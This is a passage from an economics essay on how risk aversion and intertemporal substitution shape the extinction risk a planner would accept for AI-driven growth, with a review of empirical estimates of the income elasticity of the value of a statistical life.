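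The substitution parameter σ usually has a modest effect on the level of risk. With γ = 1.5, as in the published simulation, lowering σ from 1.5 to 0.5 eventually makes the hazard about 11% higher at any given level of technology. Raising it to 3 makes the hazard about 6% lower.

A higher σ can also raise the hazard, because its effect depends on whether V is above or below current consumption. A planner with a high σ wants to even out the present and the future, so it consumes more now and buys less safety if growth makes the future better than the present, but buys more safety if danger makes the risk-adjusted future worse. With γ = 0.5, the effects of growth and danger happen to cancel at the simulation's values, so σ makes no difference. If r were 1% instead of 2%, the long-run hazard would be 0.17% with σ = 0.5 and 0.33% with σ = 2.

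These results require V to be finite. V is always finite if σ is at least 1, but if σ is below 1, r must exceed (1−σ)G. In the example, a planner with γ = 2 and σ = 0.5 needs an r above about 0.33%. A more patient planner could always do better by postponing consumption further, so no plan would be best.

The combination of γ above 1 and σ below 1 also needs care on technical grounds. *Equilibrium prices under hidden Markov fundamentals* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether standard Epstein–Zin utility is well founded over an infinite horizon when risk aversion and the substitution elasticity are both above 1. The path described here is the limit of the best finite-horizon plan as the horizon lengthens.

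### A hazard that nobody can remove

Some risk may remain however much society spends on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that humanity's annual chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids is below 1 in 870,000, and they include this kind of risk in the discount rate. AI might leave a larger remaining risk. In the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner find that when extinction risk cannot be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

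Treating extinction risk as part of the discount rate works under time-separable utility but generally fails when γ and σ differ. The hazard is multiplied by M(V) in the law of motion, so its weight depends on how much society has to lose.

Suppose consumption is steady and the hazard is constant. V is then constant as well, and the law of motion becomes

λM(V) = r[(c/V)^(1−σ) − 1]/(1−σ).

Even if nobody can remove this hazard, the planner would still be willing to pay something for a small, brief reduction in it. Relative to consumption, the most they would pay per unit of hazard is M(V)(V/c)^(1−σ)/r. Using the previous equation to replace M(V) gives

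VSL/c = (1/λ)[1 − (V/c)^(1−σ)]/(1−σ).

With σ = γ = 2, r = 2%, λ = 0.1%, c = 1 and d = 1/7, the equation for V becomes 0.001(7V − 1) = 0.02(1 − V), so V is 7/9. The planner would pay 1,000 × (9/7 − 1), or about 286 years of consumption per unit of hazard. Time-separable utility gives the same answer more directly. A year of life is worth six years of consumption, and dividing six by r + λ = 2.1% gives about 286.

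The table shows what happens as society gets richer while r, λ and d stay the same. All values are in years of consumption.

| γ | σ | Today's wealth | 10 times richer | 100 times richer | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 286 | 3,286 | 33,286 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 207 | 775 | 1,326 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 65 | 96 | 106 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 59 | 84 | 92 | 95 |

High risk aversion is no longer enough to make the ratio of the price of safety to consumption rise without limit. If σ is below 1, the ratio can never exceed 1/[λ(1−σ)], which is 2,000 years in the second row. If σ is at least 1, the ratio can rise without limit, but only if V falls ever further behind consumption. This requires M to approach r/[λ(σ−1)], or to grow without limit if σ is exactly 1. In the two rows with σ = 2, M must approach 20, which it can do if γ is 2, but it can never exceed 2 if γ is 0.5. When the hazard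 is low, γ must therefore be at least 1 for the ratio to rise without limit. If γ is below 1, the ratio instead approaches 1/[r(1−γ) + λ(1−σ)].

The rule that both parameters must be at least 1 has an exception for high hazards. If σ is above 1 and γ is below 1, the price stays limited only if λ is less than r(1−γ)/(σ−1). With r = 2%, σ = 2 and γ = 0.5, this threshold is 1% a year. At or above it, the price rises without limit despite the low risk aversion. When d is zero, a permanent hazard makes every future worthless at the same kind of threshold. When d is positive, V stays above zero but doesn't grow as fast as consumption.

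The role of σ differs between the two models because the future's value changes differently in each. When society can control the hazard, it makes the world safer as it gets richer, so V keeps pace with consumption. The planner never has to choose between a rich present and a future that danger has made much less valuable, so σ has no lasting effect on how fast the price of safety rises.

When the hazard is permanent and γ is at least 1, the planner does face that choice. With σ = γ = 2 and a hazard of 0.1% a year, V cannot exceed 3, even if consumption is a thousand times today's level. Life today is luxurious, but the risk of losing everything makes the future worth little by comparison. Risk aversion creates this gap, and σ determines how much present consumption the planner would give up to narrow it. If σ is below 1, the planner tolerates the gap and will pay only a limited multiple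 of consumption.

A permanent hazard can also weaken efforts against dangers that society could remove. Suppose Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner faces an additional hazard λ₀ that no amount of spending can change. If γ is above 1 and σ is at least 1, the controllable hazard still falls to zero. If σ is below 1, it settles at

λ₀(1−σ)/(b+σ−1).

With b = 2 and σ = 0.5, that is one third of λ₀. If the unavoidable hazard were 0.1% a year, the planner would accept about another 0.03% a year of preventable risk. If the only unavoidable hazard were the natural one, this extra risk would be less than one in 2.6 million a year.

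## Preferences under which either parameter is enough

The results so far for separate γ and σ come from Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, which can lead to dominated choices, such as saving most of one's money for a period one will probably not live to see. Risk-sensitive preferences never do, and they change which trait makes a rich planner cautious. With them, either a σ above 1 or any aversion to risk over lifetime utility is enough to make acceptable risk vanish as society gets richer.

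### Why the risk adjustment is exponential

Preferences are monotone if a person never chooses an option when another would be better in every possible state of the world. Time-separable expected utility has this property. In *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, Bommier and colleagues prove that only two families of recursive preferences share it: Uzawa–Epstein preferences, in which the discount rate depends on consumption, and risk-sensitive preferences. In their work on household finance, they add that only the risk-sensitive family is flexible enough to separate risk aversion from the substitution elasticity.

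The exponential form can be derived by comparing two plans. The first gives more consumption this year. The second gives more utility later, by the same amount in every state, so that lifetime utility is equal under the two plans whatever happens. A monotone planner must be indifferent between them. Switching to the second plan adds a constant to the utility of every possible future, so the certainty equivalent of the future must rise by that constant. Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017) prove this property, called translation invariance, as a step towards their theorem in *Supplement to "On Monotone Recursive Preferences"*. If the planner adjusts for risk by averaging some function of utility, that function must then be exponential or linear.

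The Epstein–Zin–Weil certainty equivalent, by contrast, generally doesn't rise by a constant when that constant is added to utility in every state. Instead, it doubles if every possible V doubles. The two properties coincide when σ = 1, because utility is then the logarithm of V, and multiplying V by a number adds a constant to utility. This is why Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences with σ = 1 are monotone.

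Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced risk-sensitive preferences in 1995, originally as a control problem with risk-adjusted costs, according to *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021). With a chance π of surviving to the next period and the utility of death set to zero, the recursion is

Uₜ = (1−β) u(cₜ) − (β/k) log( πₜ Eₜ[e^(−kUₜ₊₁)] + 1 − πₜ ).

Here u is Jones's utility function with σ in place of η. The term 1 − πₜ is the probability of death multiplied by e⁰ = 1. The utility of death can be set to zero because adding the same constant to the utilities of life and death changes no choice.

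The parameter k measures aversion to risk over lifetime utility, U. As k approaches zero, the recursion becomes time-separable expected utility. The size of k cannot be interpreted alone because it depends on the units of utility. Making the units ten times smaller means dividing k by ten. The product kU has no units, so it is easier to interpret. With k = 0, a planner is indifferent between an even chance of extinction and keeping half of the future's utility for certain. That share falls to 38% if kU is 1 and to 21% if kU is 3.

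Bommier and Le Grand, in *A Robust Approach to Risk Aversion*, give another reason to use this family. They find that risk-sensitive preferences are the only recursive preferences that are monotone, apply the same rules at every date, and can be ranked from less to more risk-averse. One drawback is that a planner with a positive k prefers to learn early how an uncertain future will turn out, although this preference weakens as β approaches 1.

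### Two ways to make acceptable risk vanish

Consider again a single gamble on AI. Let U₀ be lifetime utility without AI and U₁ lifetime utility if AI succeeds. Both are now plain discounted sums, as in Jones's model, without the factor 1 − β, which only rescales k. The planner is indifferent when

e^(−kU₀) = (1−p*) e^(−kU₁) + p*,

and solving for the acceptable risk gives

p* = (e^(−kU₀) − e^(−kU₁)) / (1 − e^(−kU₁)).

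As k approaches zero, this becomes 1 − U₀/U₁, which is Jones's formula.

Suppose society gets richer and the proportional gain from AI stays the same. If σ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, and U₀ and U₁ both approach it. The difference between them disappears while the loss from extinction remains, so p* falls to zero for any k, including k = 0.

If σ is below 1, U₀ and U₁ grow without limit. With k = 0, their ratio approaches a constant and p* stays positive, but with any positive k, e^(−kU₀) falls to zero and so does p*. In the borderline case σ = 1, p* falls very slowly if k = 0, as it does for Jones's planner with log utility. If k is positive, p* falls as a power of wealth, and the preferences are the same as Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences with γ = 1 + k/r.

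The table shows the acceptable risk for an AI that would immediately and permanently double a steady level of consumption. In the risk-sensitive rows, a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, and k is either zero or set so that kU₀ is 1 at today's wealth. The last row uses d = 1/7.

| Preferences | Today's wealth | 10 times richer | 100 times richer | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive, σ = 2, k = 0 | 7.7% | 0.72% | 0.071% | 0 |
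| Risk-sensitive, σ = 2, k > 0 | 4.4% | 0.38% | 0.038% | 0 |
| Risk-sensitive, σ = 0.5, k = 0 | 12% | 20% | 26% | 29% |
| Risk-sensitive, σ = 0.5, k > 0 | 7.0% | 7.2% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Epstein–Zin–Weil, σ = 2, γ = 0.5 | 40% | 32% | 30% | 29% |

In the fourth row, wealth makes no difference at first and then a great deal. The planner's relative risk aversion over steady levels of consumption explains why. Under risk-sensitive preferences it is

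σ + (k/r) V^(1−σ).

With σ = 0.5 and the k in the table, this is 0.67 today. It reaches 1 when society is nine times richer and 2.2 when a hundred times richer, so the planner becomes cautious only after a long period of growth.

The same formula shows why either parameter is enough. When k is zero or positive, risk aversion is at least σ, so it is above 1 whenever σ is. If σ is below 1, a positive k eventually raises risk aversion above 1.

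This rising risk aversion is also a weakness. With σ = 0.5, a society 10,000 times richer than today's would have a relative risk aversion of about 17, so it would turn down even very favourable gambles over its standard of living. The result for σ below 1 therefore depends on accepting this attitude to ordinary economic risk as well as to extinction.

Under Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, risk aversion is γ regardless of σ, and a γ below 1 can remove the ceiling that σ puts on utility. With σ = 2, steady consumption V gives utility u = 7 − 1/V, which never exceeds 7. But a planner with γ = 0.5 ranks gambles by the expected value of √V, which equals 1/√(7 − u) and goes to infinity as u approaches 7. The planner therefore places enormous value on small gains in utility near the ceiling and keeps gambling for them. An exponential function of utility can't remove the ceiling, because it is finite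 whenever utility is finite. This would be true even with a negative k, which would represent a liking for risk over lifetime utility.

### Continuing danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, in which a planner gives up consumption to reduce the hazard rate, gives a similar result if society can keep making itself safer. Shortening the period in the recursion to an instant shows how U changes while humanity survives:

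U̇ = rU − u(c) + λ(e^(kU) − 1)/k.

The last term is the loss from extinction risk. It is λU when k is zero and larger when k is positive. The planner consumes up to the point where

c^(1−σ) = bλ(e^(kU) − 1)/k.

If σ is above 1, U approaches a ceiling, so the hazard falls in proportion to c^(1−σ), as it does under time-separable utility with η = σ. A positive k lowers the hazard but doesn't change how fast it eventually falls. With σ = 2 and the simulation's other values, the hazard falls by 0.67% a year in the long run. The Epstein–Zin–Weil planner with σ = 2 and γ = 0.5 instead lets the hazard level off at 0.5% a year.

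If σ is below 1 and k is zero, the hazard settles at a positive level and extinction is certain. With any positive k, humanity instead has a positive chance of surviving for ever, although a very small k would take a long time to have this effect. If consumption grew exponentially, U, and therefore e^(kU), would grow faster than the hazard could feasibly fall, so the planner slows consumption growth towards zero and puts almost all further progress into safety. With σ = 0.5, consumption eventually grows with the square of time, and the hazard falls at a rate that approaches 2% a year.

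A hazard that nobody can remove is an exception. In that case, whatever the value of k, the price of a brief reduction in danger can rise without limit relative to consumption only if σ is at least 1. If consumption and the hazard are constant, the equation for U̇ implies that this price is at most v(c)/λ years of consumption per unit of hazard. When σ is below 1, v(c) approaches 1/(1−σ), which limits the price. With σ = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.1% a year, the limit is 2,000 years, the same as under Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences.

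### Longer lives with aversion to risk over utility

When η is 2, Jones's planner accepts little extinction risk for faster growth alone, but accepts a risk of about 30% if AI also halves ordinary mortality. Risk-sensitive preferences can represent this case because U adds up the utility of everyone alive, including the extra people who survive when mortality falls.

With σ = 2, U₀ is 325. It rises to 350 if AI makes consumption infinite immediately and to 466.7 if AI also halves mortality. The table shows the acceptable risk for these two cases and for 10% growth.

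| If AI succeeds | k = 0 | kU₀ = 1 | kU₀ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 29% | 16% | 3.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the mortality | 30% | 17% | 3.7% |
| Limit for any prize | 100% | 37% | 5.0% |

When kU₀ is 3, longer lives still more than triple the acceptable risk for infinite consumption, but only from 1.1% to 3.7%. Jones argues that longer lives escape the diminishing returns of extra consumption, but this holds only if k is zero. If k is positive, lifetime utility itself has diminishing returns, so adding 44% to a future that already exists is worth much less than 44% of what extinction would destroy.

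The last row of the table follows from letting U₁ go to infinity, which gives p* = e^(−kU₀). No prize can justify a risk above this limit, whether the prize is consumption, longer lives or more people.

This limit changes Jones's result that a patient planner would accept a risk of about 91% for infinite consumption and longer lives. Under his lower discount rate, U₀ is 1,234. If k keeps the value that made kU₀ equal to 1 at the higher discount rate, the acceptable risk is 2.2%. If k falls so that kU₀ is 1 again, it is 37%. Whether patience makes this planner bolder or more cautious therefore depends on how k changes with the discount rate, which theory alone doesn't determine.

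The effect is clearest in Jones's example of doubled lifespans and no discounting. Lifetime utility doubles there, so the formula for p* reduces to

p* = 1/(1 + e^(kU₀)).

This is 50% if k is zero, as Jones finds, but 27% if kU₀ is 1 and 4.7% if kU₀ is 3.

The formula also applies to one person deciding alone. Bommier and Villeneuve (2008), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, point out that the standard model of the value of life assumes people are neutral towards risk over how long they live. Without discounting, someone with those preferences and constant consumption is indifferent between living 40 more years for certain and an even chance of living 80 more years or dying immediately. Someone with a positive k chooses the certain 40 years. So a person could reject Jones's high figures without thinking that extinction is any worse than an equal number of separate deaths.

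### Aversion to catastrophe

However, a planner who applies k to society's total utility does consider extinction worse. If each of eight billion people independently faces a 10% risk of death, almost exactly 10% of them will die, so the planner faces hardly any uncertainty about the total. A 10% chance that everyone dies has the same expected number of deaths but leaves the total very uncertain.

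If total utility is proportional to the number of survivors, a planner with k = 0 regards a 10% chance of extinction as just as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. The equivalent share of certain deaths rises to 16% if kU is 1 and 36% if kU is 3.

Bommier and colleagues explain in their paper on climate collapse that this is a preference for catastrophe avoidance. A society with this preference would rather lose a known number of people than face a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. Bommier and Zuber showed in 2008 that aversion to risk over lifetime utility implies this preference when welfare is constant and only society's lifespan is uncertain.

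The parameter k has little effect on smaller disasters. Even if kU is 3, the planner would treat a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills 1% of the population as only about 1.4% worse than the certain death of 0.1%. For extinction, the same planner multiplies the expected loss by 3.6. *Recursive Preferences and the Value of Life. Theory and Application to Epidemics* uses risk-sensitive preferences to study how a benevolent planner should trade consumption against mortality in a pandemic. We can't infer much about extinction from conclusions about ordinary pandemics, because k matters much more when the whole future is at stake.

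The climate paper by Bommier and colleagues shows how much preferences can change policy when greenhouse gases raise the hazard of collapse. They compare a planner who has time-separable preferences and discounts future utility at 1.5% a year with one who has no such impatience but is averse to risk over lifetime utility. These are two extreme cases of risk-sensitive preferences. They choose the second planner's risk aversion so that both planners arrive at the same interest rate when emissions don't affect the hazard. In that case, the two economies are almost identical.

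The two planners diverge once emissions affect the hazard. In the low-risk scenario, tripling the stock of greenhouse gases from its pre-industrial level adds 0.01% a year to the hazard. The time-separable planner never adopts cleaner technology, while the risk-averse planner keeps the stock from doubling. When the added hazard is 100 times higher, the risk-averse planner immediately diverts about 40% of output to cutting emissions. The time-separable planner then behaves much as the risk-averse one did in the low-risk scenario, so changing the preferences has about the same effect as multiplying the added hazard by 100.

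But the planners in this comparison differ in impatience as well as risk aversion, because the risk-averse planner has no impatience. When Bommier and colleagues lower the time-separable planner's discount rate to 0.1%, its policy moves close to the risk-averse planner's. Their equations also show the effect of discounting. With constant consumption and a constant hazard μ, the risk-averse planner values a reduction in the hazard at u/(u′μ), which doesn't depend on the strength of its risk aversion. The time-separable planner, who discounts at rate θ, values it at u/(u′(μ+θ)). Much of the 100-fold difference therefore seems to come from discounting. The one-time gamble gives clearer evidence of the effect of risk aversion, because U₀ and U₁ stay the same as k changes.

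### Is extinction worse than an equal number of deaths?

Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of people because each individual's chance of dying is the same in both cases. A planner who treats the two differently can overrule everyone. Suppose society must choose between a 10% chance of extinction and a policy under which each person independently has an 11% chance of dying. People who care only about their own survival would all prefer the 10% chance of extinction. A planner whose kU is 1 would choose the policy, because that planner considers a 10% chance of extinction as bad as losing 16% of the population for certain.

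Bommier and colleagues acknowledge that such a planner may accept lower expected welfare for individuals to reduce the risk to society as a whole. They also report an argument by the economist Marc Fleurbaey for preferring the shared risk. When some people die and others live, the survivors end up much better off than the dead. A planner might dislike that inequality, which extinction avoids because everyone has the same fate.

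Others they cite, including Ralph Keeney and Peter Fishburn, consider it more natural to avoid catastrophes. Bommier and colleagues don't claim either kind of planner is right, but they object to setting this aversion to zero just to make a model easier to solve.

A planner who isn't averse to risk can also have a reason to treat the two cases differently, because the population may recover after 10% of people die but can't recover from extinction. Suppose the shortfall in population shrinks by 2% a year and welfare per person is constant. The certain death of 10% of people then reduces society's discounted future utility by 5% if r is 2%, and by about 0.5% if r is 0.1%. A 10% chance of extinction reduces it by 10% in expectation at either rate, so a patient planner with k = 0 and r = 0.1% would consider the extinction risk about 21 times as bad as the certain deaths.

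Jones's main model leaves out this difference because it assumes a constant birth rate, so a population that loses a tenth of its members stays a tenth smaller forever. In his example with a fixed number of births each year, the population would recover within a lifetime.

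## What willingness to pay for safety reveals about the two parameters

Under Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences with a fixed d, acceptable risk falls towards zero as wealth grows only if γ is at least 1, and humanity can survive a controllable danger for ever only if γ is above 1. Asset prices suggest that γ is above 1, but they reflect choices about money. Payments for safety are more direct evidence, and the model predicts how quickly these payments should rise with income.

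### The income elasticity of the VSL

The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. Safety is a luxury if the elasticity is above 1.

Suppose the yearly risk of death is low, so that the certainty equivalent m is almost equal to V, the value of the future if the person survives. Dividing the value of slightly better survival by the value of slightly more consumption then gives

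VSL = [β/(1−β)] × c^σ V^(1−σ) × A, with A = [(V/d)^(γ−1) − 1]/(γ−1).

A is the value of life in units of lifetime consumption. If consumption is steady, A equals the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts this ratio at about 6.

Now raise consumption by 1% at every date. V also rises by 1%, so c^σ V^(1−σ) rises by 1% whatever σ is. Differentiating A shows that it rises by γ − 1 + 1/A percent. The two effects add up to

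income elasticity of the VSL = γ + 1/A.

When γ and σ both equal η, this matches the earlier result that v(c) rises by η − 1 + 1/v percent. With A = 6, the elasticity is 1.17 if γ is 1 and 2.17 if γ is 2.

σ matters only through the estimate of A. Take someone whose VSL is 300 times their current consumption, with r and future growth both at 2%. A is then 12 if σ is 2 and 3 if σ is 0.5. With γ = 2, the elasticity is 2.08 in the first case and 2.33 in the second, a small difference for such a large change in σ.

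The elasticity, γ + 1/A, cannot be below 1. If γ is below 1, A is at most 1/(1−γ), so 1/A is at least 1−γ. The elasticity is exactly 1 when d is zero, which with A = 6 means a γ of 0.83. An elasticity slightly above 1 therefore doesn't show that γ is above 1. With A = 6, the elasticity would have to exceed 1.17.

### Estimates from wages and surveys

Most estimates of willingness to pay for safety come from labour markets, where dangerous jobs tend to pay more than similar safe ones. Viscusi and Aldy (2002), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and estimated an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6.

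In *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, Costa and Kahn (2003) instead followed the United States over time. They matched census data on the wages of full-time male workers to death rates in each industry, and ran the same regressions for each census year from 1940 to 1980. The VSL rose from about $1 million to between $4 million and $5 million in 1990 prices. The implied elasticity with respect to national income per person is 1.5 or 1.7, depending on the form of the wage equation.

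Jobs also became much safer over those 40 years. If demand for safety had stayed the same, the extra pay workers needed for each unit of risk should have fallen as safety became more plentiful. It rose instead, which Costa and Kahn take as strong evidence that demand increased.

But Costa and Kahn fit the elasticity to only five points, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.9 to 2.1 for the lower estimate and 1.3 to 2.1 for the higher one. Other things besides income also changed. They note that longer and healthier retirements give young workers more to lose.

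Later studies mostly find lower income elasticities. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) used 953 estimates from 68 labour-market studies and compared estimates within the same study. It found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States and about 1.1 for 13 other countries. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used surveys of what people say they would pay for safety. It found an average elasticity of 0.94 to 1.05, or 0.65 to 0.80 after controlling for other differences.

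The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* has the largest dataset, which combines wage, consumer-market and survey evidence from 276 studies in 49 countries between 1970 and 2023. Its main estimate is 1.1, with a confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.55. When the OECD uses only changes within each country over time, the estimate rises to 1.6, but the interval runs from −1.5 to 4.8.

Two other studies that follow people or countries over time support Costa and Kahn's finding. Viscusi and Masterman report that Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak found elasticities above 1 at every wage level in American panel data. Costa and Kahn cite a study of Taiwan from 1982 to 1997, in which Hammitt and co-authors found elasticities of 1.5 to 2.5.

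Subtracting 1/A from each elasticity gives the γ it implies:

| Estimate | Elasticity | γ if A = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Aldy | 0.5–0.6 | None |
| Viscusi and Masterman, United States | 0.5–0.7 | None |
| Masterman and Viscusi, without controls | 0.94–1.05 | 0.83–0.88, or none |
| Viscusi and Masterman, other countries | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| OECD, all variation | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| OECD, within countries | 1.6 | 1.5 |
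| Costa and Kahn | 1.5–1.7 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Hammitt and co-authors, Taiwan | 1.5–2.5 | 1.3–2.3 |

The central estimates from international data fall just below the threshold that separates a society that can survive from one that eventually goes extinct, while those from changes over time fall above it. None is precise enough to show which side of the threshold the true value is on, because the implied elasticity rises only from 1.12 to 1.22 as γ rises from 0.95 to 1.05.

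The model does correctly predict that the elasticity falls as people become richer, because A rises and 1/A shrinks. For someone with γ = 1, the elasticity is 2 when A is 1 and 1.17 when A is 6. The OECD finds elasticities of 1.16 to 2.14 in low- and middle-income countries and generally lower, mostly insignificant ones in rich countries. Viscusi and Masterman find that the elasticity falls from 2.58 near the bottom of the range of VSLs to 0.35 near the top, which is a larger fall than the model allows.

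### What an elasticity below one would mean

No values of γ, σ or d in this class of models can produce an elasticity of 0.5, so an estimate of 0.5 is not evidence for low risk aversion. If the true elasticity is 0.5, these models are wrong about how wealth affects the value of life.

One way to change the model is to let d rise with income. If d rises in proportion to consumption, as Martin and Pindyck assume, the elasticity is 1 for every γ, so the data can't be used to estimate risk aversion. An elasticity of 0.55 with γ = 2 and A = 6 would require d to rise by 1.4% for every 1% rise in consumption. A society ten times richer would then have a d about 24 times as high, and with enough growth people would prefer to be dead.

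Another way to get an elasticity below 1 is to assume that life is worth living even with no consumption. Under time-separable utility the elasticity is η + 1/v, which can be below 1 if η is low and ū is positive. With v = 6, an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6 requires an η between 0.33 and 0.43. Safety is then a necessity, and a richer planner would accept more risk for the same proportional gain.

Córdoba and Ripoll offer a third explanation. In their model, the longer lives of people in rich countries lower the income elasticity of VSL below 1, but the effect is too small to explain estimates near 0.5. Their figures for Zimbabwe and Luxembourg, whose incomes differ about 400-fold, imply an elasticity of 0.94. An elasticity of 0.5 would require the ratio of VSL to income to be about 20 times as high in Zimbabwe as in Luxembourg, but in their model it is about 1.5 times as high.

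Córdoba and Ripoll also rely on fragile data. Across the international studies they plot, the ratio of the value of a statistical life (VSL) to income correlates at −0.47 with income, but they acknowledge that three studies of India produce this result. Those studies put the VSL at $1 million or more for workers who earned $778 a year. Costa and Kahn list another study of India with a VSL of only $0.2 million to $0.4 million.

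Measurement problems could also push the elasticity estimates down. Viscusi and Masterman argue that researchers outside the United States treat American results as a guide to what is plausible. In their data the average VSL is $15.6 million abroad and $13.0 million in the United States, although incomes abroad are about 30% lower. If foreign VSL estimates cluster around the American figure, the VSL will seem less sensitive to income than it is. But other biases push the elasticity estimates up. When Viscusi and Masterman correct for journals' reluctance to publish low or negative values, the American elasticity falls from 0.72 to 0.52.

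Temporary income can also distort the estimates, because the formula applies to a lasting change in consumption and a person's wage in one year is partly luck. If half of the variation in measured income were temporary and people saved or borrowed to keep consumption steady, a true elasticity of 2.17 would be measured as about 1.1. If people could not smooth a temporary gain, only this year's consumption would rise, the VSL would rise by σ percent, and the estimate would measure the wrong parameter. Evans and Smith suggest that estimates may also be low because people respond to a shock such as an unexpected medical bill by working more, and a commitment such as a mortgage alters that response.

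These problems make the agreement among cross-sectional studies weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, but they don't make the studies that follow changes over time reliable. The OECD also finds that, at a given income, more recent studies report lower VSLs, which is hard to reconcile with a value of life that grows faster than income. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* adopts an elasticity of 1, with 0.5 as a check for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones, so governments that follow this advice assume that safety is not a luxury.

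### The rising share of health spending

Health spending also reflects this preference. In a 2004 draft, Hall and Jones report that health took 5.2% of American resources in 1950, 9.4% in 1975 and 15.4% in 2000. They attribute the rise to a low substitution elasticity. But when risk aversion and intertemporal substitution are separate parameters, the luxury effect works through A, as it does for the VSL, so the relevant parameter at low mortality is γ.

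Hall and Jones's basic model fits the data with a curvature of 1.8 and projects a health share of nearly 30% by 2050. A fuller version projects about 33%. They choose the curvature and the constant in utility to match the health shares in 1950 and 2000, so the fit does not test the theory.

Total resources per person roughly tripled in the 50 years to 2000, and the fitted model implies that the value of a year of life rose by about 2.3% for every 1% rise in consumption. Costa and Kahn estimate a lower elasticity from wages, 1.5 to 1.7, with which the same model would predict a health share of only 8% to 10% in 2000. An elasticity of 1 would have left the share at 5.2%, and one of 0.55 would have cut it to about 3%. So either the value of life rose faster than the wage estimates imply, or something else accounts for around half or more of the increase in the health share.

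Ageing is one possible explanation, and the one Córdoba and Ripoll favour. If ageing is the only cause, spending on a typical 40-year-old should stay a constant share of income, whereas a luxury effect should raise that share at every age.

Medical care's share of spending also rises when care becomes more expensive and people can't easily do without it, even if the value of life only keeps pace with income. Hall and Jones's basic model rules this out by assuming that a 1% rise in medical spending always improves health by the same percentage. Under that assumption, the best share doesn't depend on how much care a dollar buys.

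Institutions could also raise health spending, since insurance lets patients buy care that is worth less to them than it costs. Hall and Jones leave out arrangements such as Medicare and employers' insurance because they ask what level of spending would be best. Jones accepts that American institutions surely explain part of the rise, but the health share has risen in every OECD country with data, which suggests a more general cause. Medical research also grew from about 7% of American research spending in 1960 to more than 25% in 2006. That fits a growing demand for longer life, although wider insurance coverage would also make medical research more profitable.

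The health share is therefore hard to reconcile with an elasticity well below 1, but it can't show whether γ is 1.1 or 1.8.

### New goods and the growth of utility

These estimates all assume that the relationship between consumption and utility stays the same over time. Trammell argues in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that it probably changes, because new products keep appearing. An unlimited supply of the goods on sale in London in 1500 would probably be worth less to a typical person than a large enough supply of the goods on sale there in 2025.

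Only choices that involve a risk of death can show how much new goods raise the value of being alive. Suppose utility is ū + log c, and new goods raise ū every year. Saving depends on the value of an extra dollar, and gambling with money depends on how quickly that value falls as consumption rises. Neither depends on ū, so people would save and invest exactly as before while the value of being alive kept rising.

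Trammell therefore combines the VSL with interest rates. Multiplying the VSL by the value of an extra dollar gives the utility of life. Interest rates show how quickly savers expect the value of a dollar to fall. If R is the total return on a safe investment over t years and δ is the rate at which people discount future utility, then

growth in the utility of life = (growth in the VSL) × e^(δt) / R.

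Everything can stay in ordinary dollars, so the method needs no measure of inflation or real consumption.

Between 1940 and 2024, the VSL rose about 130-fold in these terms, to $13.7 million, while an investment in Treasury bills grew 19.65-fold. The utility of life therefore rose 6.7-fold without discounting, or about 36-fold with a 2% discount rate. Under the usual method, which applies log utility to real consumption, the utility of a year of life rose only 1.9-fold. Trammell puts more weight on the period from 1940 to 1980, for which Costa and Kahn's estimates use a consistent method, and finds a similar gap.

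The gap remains after several changes to the data. Starting in 1950, to avoid the effect of the war, still gives more than a threefold rise by 1980. A slower-growing VSL, with an elasticity of 0.5, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Even if young workers could have earned a safe 7% a year, the utility of life would have risen by 61% between 1940 and 1980, compared with 46% under the usual method.

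Faster growth in utility is only one possible explanation. Trammell lists four others:

- The VSL may have grown more slowly than Costa and Kahn estimate.
- People may have become more averse to death itself, for example because fewer believe in Heaven.
- Workers may have changed their beliefs about how dangerous certain jobs are.
- The value of an extra dollar may have fallen faster than savers expected, because they were preparing for a disaster that never came.

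Trammell treats the result as weak evidence for all five.

Trammell's equation assumes time-separable utility, which makes γ and σ equal. If they differ, interest rates reflect σ, while the fall in the value of a dollar relative to the risk of death depends on γ. Suppose γ is 1.5, σ is 0.5 and consumption triples. For choices about survival, the value of a dollar falls to about a fifth of its earlier level, but an estimate based on interest rates would put it at 58%. The calculation would then overstate the growth of utility threefold. A person with high γ and low σ would produce low interest rates and a fast-rising VSL even if no new goods appeared.

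Studies that compare different people in the same year hold the available goods roughly fixed, while studies that follow one country over time include any effect of new goods on the value of life. If Trammell is right about new goods, this difference could explain why the studies over time find higher elasticities. It would also make past estimates a poor guide to the future. Trammell, who co-wrote one of the main models in which growth leads to safety, warns that new goods could raise the value of an extra dollar more than the value of life, in which case the VSL would fall.

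### From private risks to extinction

Suppose the model is right, d is fixed and Costa and Kahn's higher estimate is accurate. The level of the VSL then determines A, the elasticity determines γ, and together they determine d. A planner could use these values to calculate an acceptable risk of extinction. For an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10%, with r = 2%, σ = 2 and A = 6, the confidence interval of 1.3 to 2.1 gives an acceptable risk between about 15% and 10%.

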